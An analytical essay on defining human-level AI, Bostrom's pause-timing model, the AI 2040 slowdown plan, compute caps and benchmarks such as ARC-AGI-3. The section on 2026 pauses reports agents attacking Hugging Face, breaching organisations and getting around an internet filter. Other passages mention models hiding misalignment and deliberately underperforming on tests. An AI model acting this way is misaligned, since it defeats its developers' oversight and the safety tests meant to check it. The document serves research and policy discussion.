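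LeCun's argument is also incomplete, because human specialisation doesn't by itself show that AI will be specialised differently, particularly when it learns from human data. On this point, Goldfeder and colleagues rely on Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with some things people find easy, such as moving around, but do well at some that people find hard, such as chess. They explain it by evolution, which honed the skills needed for survival. Critics of the paradox include Arvind Narayanan, an AGI sceptic, who calls it "neither true nor useful" on the site AI as Normal Technology.

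Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI as a goal with systems that adapt quickly to useful tasks, and would measure those systems by how fast they learn new skills. This measure doesn't provide a single human level either, because how fast people learn depends on the task. They learn to recognise a face far faster than they learn to multiply large numbers in their heads. Goldfeder and colleagues also aim to exceed people at any task people can do, and they object to measuring progress specifically against human intelligence.

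### A standard that moves, and a threshold that may not matter

Human performance also changes as people get better tools, so Genewein and colleagues tie their definitions to the people and technology of a particular date. Ordinary AI already raises this problem, because someone allowed to use a system can submit its answers and score at least as well as it does, if a little more slowly. If "people" includes people using the AI, the AI can hardly exceed them except in speed, and a promise that it won't exceed them means very little. Fixing a date avoids this but makes human level a historical standard, which later researchers may struggle to test directly once few adults are used to working without AI.

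Sayash Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the level would matter much even if someone could define it. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 post, they argued that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. As the Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises their reasoning, AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold, and the effects of AI will depend on its long-term spread through society. This is mainly a claim about consequences, since a precise level could exist without anything dramatic happening when AI reached it. But it weakens the case for stopping exactly at that level. If effects build up gradually as people adopt AI, a system slightly below human level may change society about as much as one slightly above it.

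*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) draws on similar doubts to recommend that researchers set specific goals, pursue several goals and approaches at once, and include more people in choosing them. A developer who followed this advice would specify which abilities they wanted and would not need to aim for human level in general.

### Replies to the sceptics

A vague concept can still be useful. Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" and thinks the concept worked well while AI was far from it, when the details didn't matter. *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* compares it with planning a holiday in New York. Travellers who are far away know the general direction, but as they get closer they have to decide whether they meant the state or the city, and eventually which theatre seats they want. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving similarly compared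 AGI with a region whose borders matter only on arrival. On this view, the current disagreement over the definition is a sign that AI has come close to AGI, and doesn't show that the concept was always empty.

That is a fair defence of using the term to describe where AI is heading. It helps less with stopping at human level, which requires a more exact target. The human-level region may also be wide. If the five abilities in the table each grew by half every year, the strongest would reach 100 nearly six years before the weakest.

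In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued that AI already has human-level intelligence and that the evidence is clear. Goldfeder and colleagues disagree, and deny that language alone is enough for intelligence. They cite a test proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd judged the models of early 2026 by whether employers would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job, and thought they clearly fell short. Ajeya Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence also rejected the claim that AGI had arrived, and called for clearer milestones.

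These writers use different standards, so they could agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions. If Chen and his co-authors are right, the AI that reached human level was already superhuman in many respects, so it would have matched people in one sense but also exceeded them.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) groups definitions of AGI by what they count as the achievement, judges each group by five criteria for settling public claims, and examines who wrote each definition, who profits from it and who may revise it. It then applies them all to the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

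| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Supported |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence from the labour market |
| Position in a classification of capabilities | Not supported |
| Profile on psychological tests | Not supported |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Not supported |
| Nothing, because AGI is not a yes-or-no matter | No verdict |

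The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so some of the verdicts might differ for the models of late 2026. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions, scored them and ran the test alone, and says that others still need to repeat the exercise. But the comparison shows how one claim about the same systems can pass under one definition and fail under three others. It also partly answers the sceptics, because a definition can be clear enough to test a claim against even when people disagree about which definition to use.

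People can define AGI in ways that serve their own interests. Fletcher and Khan cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied a declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits. A system could earn that much while remaining poor at many human tasks, or earn far less while matching people at all of them.

### What a developer could still match

Even if the sceptics are right, a developer could match people on one ability without exceeding them, if it specified which people and under what conditions. Definite targets include playing chess as well as a club player rated 1,500, with ten minutes a game and no outside help, and translating a set number of pages an hour at a given quality.

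To match a whole profile of human abilities, the developer would have to set each ability separately, raising some and lowering others. This would require a complete list of abilities and a way to adjust each one independently. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the space of possible skills is effectively unbounded, so testing them one by one would never end. A system held to the median adult's level on five listed abilities could still be far above any person on a sixth that nobody had thought to test.

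## The view that AI could be stopped at human level on purpose

Even if no technical limit keeps AI near human level, people might decide to hold it there. Developers would build systems about as capable as people and then wait, either for a set time or until they knew how to build more capable systems safely.

The case for building AI up to human level before stopping depends on what such systems could do during the pause. Safety researchers could study the kind of AI they worry about instead of guessing from weaker models, and they could put many copies of it to work on safety. The public would get cheaper goods and perhaps better medicine. Supporters also tend to assume that AI is not catastrophically dangerous until it has passed human level, so stopping earlier would gain little. That assumption is the weakest part of the case, because AI's abilities are so uneven that a system at the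 median person's level on most tasks could already be superhuman at breaking into computers.

### Bostrom's calculation

Nick Bostrom, who predicted in a TED talk that AI would not stop at human level, now favours a short pause around that point. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, but a launch that went wrong could kill everyone. He asks which launch date would give people alive today the longest expected lives.

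His basic timing model has four inputs. He assumes that without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left, with a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. He also assumes that after a successful launch everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live 1,400 more years on average. The other two inputs are the chance that an immediate launch would kill everyone and the share of that risk that safety work removes each year. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would give the longer expected life at any risk below about 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 more years gives an expected 42 years, compared with 40 without a launch.

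When waiting is possible, the best delay in years is

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),\qquad r=-\ln(1-g)$$

where p₀ is the initial risk, g is the share of it removed each year, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the fraction inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

Suppose the initial risk is 20 per cent and safety work halves it every year. Then r is about 0.69, the fraction is about 5.9, and the best delay is about 2.6 years. By then the risk has fallen to 3.4 per cent, while the average person has had a 6 per cent chance of dying of something else. Any further wait would cost more expected life through ordinary deaths than it saved by making AI safer. The same formula gives these results for other rates of safety progress, always starting from a risk of 20 per cent:

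| Risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 18.6% |
| 25% | 3.3 years | 7.8% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% |

Waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile if safety work is very slow, and only a short wait is needed if it is very fast. In the slowest case, the best choice under the formula is to launch immediately, even with a one-in-five chance that the launch kills everyone.

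That result follows from Bostrom's choice to count only the lives of people who already exist. He leaves future generations to other work, although he notes that including them could justify very long delays. Critics have objected that living people want more than long lives, and that many of them want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replies in part that concern for grandchildren favours delay and concern for ageing parents favours haste, so the two may roughly cancel out. That reply doesn't address people's wish for humanity to survive.

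#### Why the pause comes late

The basic model assumes that someone could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom then drops both assumptions. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors, without knowing which design will matter. Once it exists, they can run the actual system in a confined setting, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". He assumes that progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, roughly at the pace before AGI for several years, and then very slow.

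Waiting a year therefore achieves the most just after AGI arrives, and in many of Bostrom's scenarios the best pause at that point lasts months or a few years. In some, it is even better to reach AGI sooner, because the windfall then comes sooner. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom's advice depends heavily on the windfall, which is a plausible assumption. If a capable system could hide its faults from the people testing it, having the real system to study would help much less. Bostrom declines to define AGI or superintelligence precisely, and he places the pause before full deployment rather than at any measured level of ability. His paper supports a brief halt somewhere around human level but gives little support to a lasting one.

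#### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work may move underground or to less cooperative states, and an exemption for national security would push the work into the military. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance explosively when the pause ends. Enforcement could require an oppressive system of control, and a temporary ban could become permanent because each new group of leaders finds a reason to wait.

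These dangers depend on who imposes the pause. Bostrom thinks the least risky version is for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, which is shorter than most of the delays in the table. Government bans and international agreements could last longer, but they carry a greater risk of leading to militarisation or cheating, or of becoming permanent. He suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited period if they were level when dangerous systems came within reach.

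### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a much longer slowdown, in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The non-profit calls this scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* has six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that they think people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but cannot prevent it.

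Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise the plan in an interview with Kokotajlo. The United States and China agree to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI research, and other countries with major AI programmes or chip industries join them. Companies publish how they train their models. This helps safety research and lets rivals catch up, so that no single company or government controls the most capable AI. The parties agree that if the deal collapses, they will destroy the data centres built after it was made. Kokotajlo fears that a new race would otherwise start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as the old one.

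In the mid-2030s, the countries pause at "top-expert-dominating AI", which is like human experts but cheaper and faster. This is a demanding version of human level, since no one person is a top expert in every field.

The economy would still grow during such a slowdown. In the scenario, it is already growing by about 85 per cent a year in 2032–33, and governments later limit growth to one doubling a year. The number of AI workers doubles once or twice a year. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work, and most people live well on a dividend from the proceeds of AI.

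Systems paused at this level could help with alignment, the problem of getting AI to reliably do what people intend. Kokotajlo doubts that a decade of work by human researchers alone would be enough. But he finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers, each as able as a person and thinking a hundred times as fast, could solve the problem in a few years. In theory they could do 100 billion years of research in each calendar year, although experiments and computing power would limit how much they achieved.

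The AI researchers would themselves have to be trustworthy, and making AI trustworthy is part of the problem they are meant to solve. Kokotajlo warns that a misaligned system that understands its situation might hide its misalignment until it no longer needs to. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also supports combining restraint with technical work, and gives particular weight to making automated alignment researchers safe. Plan A doesn't depend on the AI researchers succeeding, because it allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

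They also considered a complete and permanent halt, which they call Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* objects that the halt would almost certainly collapse within years or decades and restart the race, perhaps in a worse political climate, and that a covert project would be more likely to succeed the longer the halt lasted. Both objections apply to some extent to Plan A, which also has to hold for years, and at a level where a cheater would gain far more.

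The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. He defends the plan as better than the alternatives because he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions.

### Other places to draw the line

Toby Ord of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative prefers the word "moratorium" to "pause", because a pause suggests that development will resume automatically, whereas a moratorium would stay in place until society found a compelling reason to lift it. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, he discusses several places to draw the line without committing to one, including a ceiling on ability, a limit on how much ability may increase each year, and limits on how much computation AI systems may use and how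 much text they may process when doing AI research.

Of these, only the ceiling would directly keep AI at human level. Suppose the law allows a system's score on some ability to rise by 10 per cent a year. A system that starts at 40, where the median adult scores 100, would still pass the adult in a little under ten years, though society would have had that time to prepare. Limits on the use of AI in AI research are meant to curb the feedback loop in which systems help to build their successors, but human researchers could still make progress without it.

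Ord accepts that a moratorium could provoke a backlash or leave many developers just below the threshold, ready to race when the moratorium ends. But he thinks it might also become easier to maintain over time, because investors would stop betting on superintelligence and researchers might come to see building it as wrong, much as most biologists have no wish to clone people.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) calls the phrase "human-level AI" too vague. He defines full AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people, and he argues that developers should not build systems that combine all three. They could still build a superhuman program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which is intelligent but narrow, or a broadly knowledgeable assistant that acts only under close supervision.

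Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine the three properties, and protect those who build more limited systems from that liability. He would also cap the computation used to train and run AI.

His proposal avoids having to find one human level, and it allows AI to exceed people in narrow fields. Someone would still have to decide how much autonomy or generality is too much. Autonomy may be the hardest of the three to control. A developer could follow the rule by releasing a general and intelligent model that waits for instructions, and a customer could soon break the rule by connecting the model to tools and running it in a loop that keeps giving it the next step.

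### Why an earlier stop might be easier

Some people want to halt AI development before it reaches human level. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until adequate safeguards exist. Supporters of an early pause have four reasons to think a stop at human level would be harder than an earlier one.

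Money is the most obvious obstacle to stopping at human level. AI that can do most people's jobs would be worth an enormous amount, and so would the next improvement to it. Companies would lose more from a pause than they would now, and they would have more money to lobby against one.

AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up research on making AI more capable. It may well help more with capability research, because developers can easily measure whether a model has become better at programming, while nobody has an equally good measure of whether it is safe. A limit would also be harder to enforce if one person with a capable model could do research that once took a team of specialists, because inspectors would have far more places to look.

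The third reason concerns a developer that plans to stop alone and use its lead for safety work. It would have to accept certain losses to avoid an uncertain danger, and its managers could tell themselves that a competitor would build the dangerous system anyway. People under this pressure are likely to find reasons to think the risk is small.

The last reason is that human-level AI could change society so much that plans made beforehand no longer fit. In Plan A's scenario, more than nine in ten Americans are out of paid work while the agreement is in force. Governments would have to maintain a difficult treaty during that upheaval.

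Supporters of an early pause concede that much of the public already dislikes AI, and that people who lose their jobs to it will probably dislike it more. Ord thinks mass unemployment could make slowing AI popular with voters. If so, the political will to stop could grow faster than the financial pressure to continue. But voters might demand a share of the profits instead, and Plan A's dividend would give them a reason to want AI to keep making money.

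Governments could prepare to slow AI before they decide whether to do it. According to a report from IFP, a US think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Building this capacity would keep a stop at human level possible without committing anyone to it.

### What a rule could measure

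A ceiling on ability needs a test, and designing one raises all the problems of defining human level. A rule against exceeding the median adult at any task would ban pocket calculators. A limit on the average score would allow superhuman hacking in a system that did badly enough at other tasks, such as writing poetry. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test, just as Turing's imagined machine made deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

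A rule could instead allow any system that passed a safety test. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts that anyone could write precise enough criteria. In one version of his model, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing catastrophe. A system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would pass a single test four times out of five, and one with a 10 per cent chance would pass nine times out of ten. Such tests would expose a terrible system fairly quickly but would do little to distinguish a moderately dangerous one from a safer one.

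Computation is much easier to count. A law could limit the number of operations used to train a model, and an inspector would not need to know anything about human intelligence to check it. The drawback is that better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations. If the legal limit is $C$ and algorithms become $a$ times as efficient each year, the effective compute that the law allows after $t$ years is

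$$E=C\,a^{t}$$

If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a fixed limit allows 27 times the original effective compute after three years; at sixfold, it allows 216 times. To keep the limit equally strict in the threefold case, a regulator would have to lower a cap of 10²⁶ operations to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ by then. If the regulator planned for threefold progress but algorithms improved sixfold, the lowered cap would allow eight times the effective compute intended.

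Nobody knows how much computation corresponds to human level either, so the first figure would be a guess. A limit on training also doesn't restrict abilities that come from using more computation when the model runs, which is one reason for Aguirre's second cap.

Limits on AI research raise a different problem, because someone has to decide what counts as research. Kokotajlo suggests, for example, requiring companies to use 80 per cent of their computation to serve customers, leaving 20 per cent for research and development. An inspector could check that split more easily than a model's intelligence, but a company that doubled its total computation would also double the amount available for research. The rule would slow a company relative to its size but set no upper limit on its research.

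### The pauses of 2026

Leading developers suspended some of their work in 2026, mostly because of what their systems had done. In July, OpenAI found that a swarm of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. It then halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

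In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering other training and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that OpenAI made the decision because an agent had got around an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

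One restriction did depend on a level of ability. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety rules, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. That level concerns cyberattacks, and a model could reach it while being worse than most people at many other tasks. Neither company tied any of these pauses to human-level ability in general. OpenAI would resume training after the September pause once it was confident in additional safeguards, so it could go ahead with a more capable model if it thought it could control it.

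## How general ability is measured against people

Anyone who wants to keep an AI system at human level needs a measure that shows when the system is above that level as well as below it. Researchers designed most existing measures to find out how far AI was behind people, and several of them don't measure ability above human level.

### Universal intelligence

The broadest measure comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It is a weighted sum of the rewards that an agent, whether a person or a program, can collect across every task a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter call each task an environment, and the total reward in each is at most 1. An environment's weight depends on the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to 1/1,024.

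Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 will say that 10 comes next. The more complicated formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a basic program that records which actions have brought rewards and mostly repeats them.

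Nobody knows what a person would score on Legg and Hutter's measure. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments but find it hard to say how they would do in complex ones. Because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses, they wonder whether a person would score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

The score cannot be calculated exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can find the length of the shortest description in every case. A tester could estimate it from a finite sample of environments, though Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, warn that building a practical test is not straightforward. The estimate would also depend on the programming language the tester chose for the descriptions. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest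 description by no more than a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small. But even a ten-bit change could alter an environment's weight about a thousandfold, which might reverse the ranking of a person and a machine with different strengths.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't also have to be a test. Mathematicians have a good definition of a random sequence, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. That is a reasonable defence of the definition, but a developer who wants to stop at human level still needs a number that marks that level.

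Even an exact score would not show that a system matched a person, because agents with different strengths can get the same score. Suppose there were only two environments, with weights of 1/2 and 1/4. An agent that collected half the reward in each would score 0.375, and so would an agent that collected three-quarters of the reward in the first and none in the second.

### Levels of AGI

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a more practical approach in their Levels of AGI, first presented in 2023. They compare a system with adults skilled at the task. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds in the middle column below. The last column converts them into scores on an imaginary test where skilled adults' scores follow a bell curve, with an average of 100 and about two-thirds between 85 and 115.

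| Level | Threshold | Score on the imaginary test |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | 100 |
| Expert | 90th percentile | 119 |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile | 135 |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | Above the highest human score |

Morris and colleagues also separate narrow systems from general ones. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces their examples of narrow systems, including smart speakers such as Siri at Competent and Deep Blue at Virtuoso. They thought general systems had reached only "Emerging", the level below Competent, by about 2024.

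On a single task, the levels give a usable definition of matching people without exceeding them. A system that is Competent but not Expert would score between 100 and 119 on the imaginary test. Across many tasks, however, the levels set a minimum but no maximum, like Genewein and colleagues' definition of AGI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Morris and colleagues grade general systems by their minimum performance across tasks.

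The word "skilled" also matters, since the median lawyer does far better on a law exam than the median adult. Genewein and colleagues equate Competent AGI with the median human level, but a system could match the median adult at most specialised tasks and still fall well short of Competent.

According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also objected in 2025 that a choice between "narrow" and "general" was too crude. They proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are. Their scale would distinguish a system that matches people at 50 tasks from one that matches them at 5,000, but it would not measure whether either system exceeded people at those tasks.

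### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its abilities. It divides cognition into ten abilities using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points to a single overall score.

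| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

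Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as saying what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete, remembering the gist of a film, and keeping to a beat. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories because it could not reliably retain what it had recently learned.

The scale ends at 100, so it can't record how far a system exceeds people. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, and a later model that solved problems no mathematician could solve would get the same 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues describe current systems as far smarter than well-educated people at some specific tasks. A total of 100 would therefore show that a system had reached human level in every ability, but not whether it exactly matched people or far surpassed them.

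It is also unclear what a real person would score. The example questions include ones on the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, which plenty of well-educated adults could not answer. Burnell and colleagues list this score among earlier efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance. If the typical graduate scored 85, a system at 100 would have exceeded the people it was meant to match.

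#### Averages and weak spots

Adding up the ten abilities lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory cannot be general, however good it is at mathematics. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The scores are $s_1$ to $s_n$, and $p$ controls how far a strong ability can compensate for a weak one. At $p=1$, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which for ten abilities is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores.

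Suppose a system scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 90, which makes it look nearly human. Its geometric mean is 0, because that mean is calculated by multiplying the scores together and one of them is 0.

Fourati's final score is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7 per cent and GPT-5 gets 24. GPT-5's score is well below its arithmetic mean, which Fourati puts at 58 and Hendrycks and colleagues put at 57, because its abilities were so uneven. If its memory storage score had risen from 0 to 30 and nothing else had changed, its total on the original scale would have risen from 57 to 60, but its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to 54.

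The low scores result partly from how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero would make the whole result zero, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth. With scores written as fractions of 1, the system with nine perfect abilities then has a geometric mean of 25 per cent. Using one billionth instead would roughly halve the mean, to 13 per cent, and no experiment could show which replacement is right.

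As support, Fourati notes that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, where the best version of GPT-5 got about 18 per cent. This is weak evidence, because the two percentages measure different things and there is no reason to expect them to match. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 95 per cent on the same puzzles, which doesn't by itself show that its abilities had become almost perfectly balanced.

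Whether weak spots should count so heavily depends partly on what the score is for. A person who can't form new memories after a brain injury might also score zero for memory storage, and the plain geometric mean would then make their general intelligence score zero. That seems wrong for someone who can still hold a conversation and solve a crossword. But such a person usually needs help to live independently, and Fourati wants the score to reflect that kind of limitation.

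Both methods have a ceiling of 100, so neither measures ability above the adult standard. To detect a match, a tester would need to remove the ceiling and report a system's highest score alongside its lowest. A system whose scores ranged from 95 to 105 would be close to the adult standard, but one whose scores ranged from 95 to 4,000 would not be, whatever its average.

### The spread of human scores

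Burnell and colleagues also divide cognition into ten faculties, though not the same ten. Theirs are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition is knowing about and controlling one's own thinking, such as noticing that an answer is only a guess.

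They calculate what percentage of their human sample a system outperforms on each faculty, instead of comparing it with one typical adult. A system might beat 80 per cent of people at reasoning and 30 per cent at social cognition. They keep the ten results separate as a profile, so strength in one faculty can't hide weakness in another.

This method comes closest to showing that a system matches people without exceeding them. A system that beat between 45 and 55 per cent of the sample on each of the ten faculties would be close to the median person in all of them. If it beat 98 per cent at memory, the profile would show the excess. Burnell and colleagues are more interested in whether systems reach human level. Their examples are a system below the median on at least one faculty, one above it on all ten, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten. But the same scores would work just as well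 for enforcing a ceiling.

The precision of the comparison depends on the sample size. If a system beats exactly half of a random sample of 100 people, the share of the population it beats could easily be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent. With 1,000 people, the range narrows to about 47 to 53 per cent. Even a large sample provides little information about the top of the scale, because 100 random adults have less than a one-in-ten chance of including anyone from the most able thousandth. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this limit and want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from a system that beats nearly the whole sample.

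A faculty score is an average over several tasks, so a median result for memory could combine perfect recall of text with very poor recall of pictures. Faculty scores also leave out speed, which Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring separately because it depends partly on hardware. A system could therefore score at the median on all ten faculties and still do a person's day of work in a minute.

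So far this is only a plan for testing, and the profiles in the paper describe imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are particularly scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They want the tasks kept private so that systems can't have seen the answers, and want an independent party to check the tasks and the results. Testers would also have to repeat each task, because the same system can produce very different results from one attempt to the next.

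### Learning an unfamiliar game

A high test score can reflect long practice instead of general ability. François Chollet, who created the ARC series of tests, therefore proposed in 2019 that researchers measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can learn, as efficiently as a person does.

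*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third test in the series, describes 135 small puzzle games played on a grid of coloured cells. Players receive no instructions and have to work out both the rules and the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols, and relied on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each key press or click counts as one action, and thinking between actions doesn't count, however long it takes.

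The score for each level of a game is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the AI took and $h$ is the human baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores 25 per cent. At 100 actions it scores 1 per cent, and if it never finishes the level it scores nothing. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels the last counts for five times as much as the first. The total for a game can't exceed 100 per cent. (The paper gives 115 per cent as the most a single level can earn, but its formula squares the limit and so allows 132.)

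To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game. For each level, it ranked those who finished by how many actions they took and chose the person in the middle. If an even number finished, it chose the less efficient of the middle two.

#### Why people score both 100 and 48 per cent

ARC Prize says people can solve 100 per cent of the games. MindStudio, a software company, put the average person's score at about 48 per cent in a blog post about GPT-6 Astra. The lower figure warrants caution because it doesn't come from the foundation that tested the players, but the two claims are compatible.

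The 100 per cent refers to the games, not the players. The foundation accepted a game only if at least two of its ten testers finished every level, and it sent the rest back to their designers. It tested 414 candidate games. A game that only one adult in five could finish would still have about a 62 per cent chance of passing.

Suppose that two of the ten testers finish a five-level game, the other eight give up after the third level, and everyone plays exactly at the baseline pace. The two finishers score 100 per cent. The other eight score 40 per cent each, because the levels they completed are worth 1, 2 and 3 points out of 15. The average score is 52 per cent, even though the game counts as one that people can solve.

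Even a group of people who all finish would usually average less than 100 per cent. If three players take 8, 10 and 12.5 actions on every level and the baseline is 10, the slowest scores 64 per cent. The middle player scores 100, and so does the fastest, because the total for a game is capped at 100. The three average 88 per cent. This example illustrates The Decoder's caution, made when the test came out, that people and machines are not measured on the same scale.

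#### What Astra's result shows

The best models scored below 1 per cent when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent or 99.9 per cent, depending on the software around it. If the average person scores roughly 48 per cent, the lower result puts Astra ahead of the average person but short of the perfect score a player would get by finishing every level at the baseline pace.

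In another run, which scored 98.6 per cent, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. Most of this advantage does not show in the percentage score. Without the limit, a player who needs half as many actions as the baseline would get 400 per cent for the level, but with it the total for the game stays at 100. Checking whether a system has exceeded human performance therefore requires the raw action counts.

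The baseline is the median player among those who finished, so the counts do not show that Astra plays better than every person. ARC Prize also recorded the fewest actions any tester took on each level, and comparing Astra with that record would better test whether it exceeds the human range. A system whose counts fell between the median and the record would play better than a typical player but remain within the human range.

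The comparison also changes if cost is included. The 98.6 per cent run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game. Testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each one they solved. Astra therefore did at least as well as people when measured by actions, but cost far more. ARC Prize points out that most of a tester's fee pays for their time, and that the energy their brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity, but anyone who hires a person instead of using a machine still has to pay the fee.

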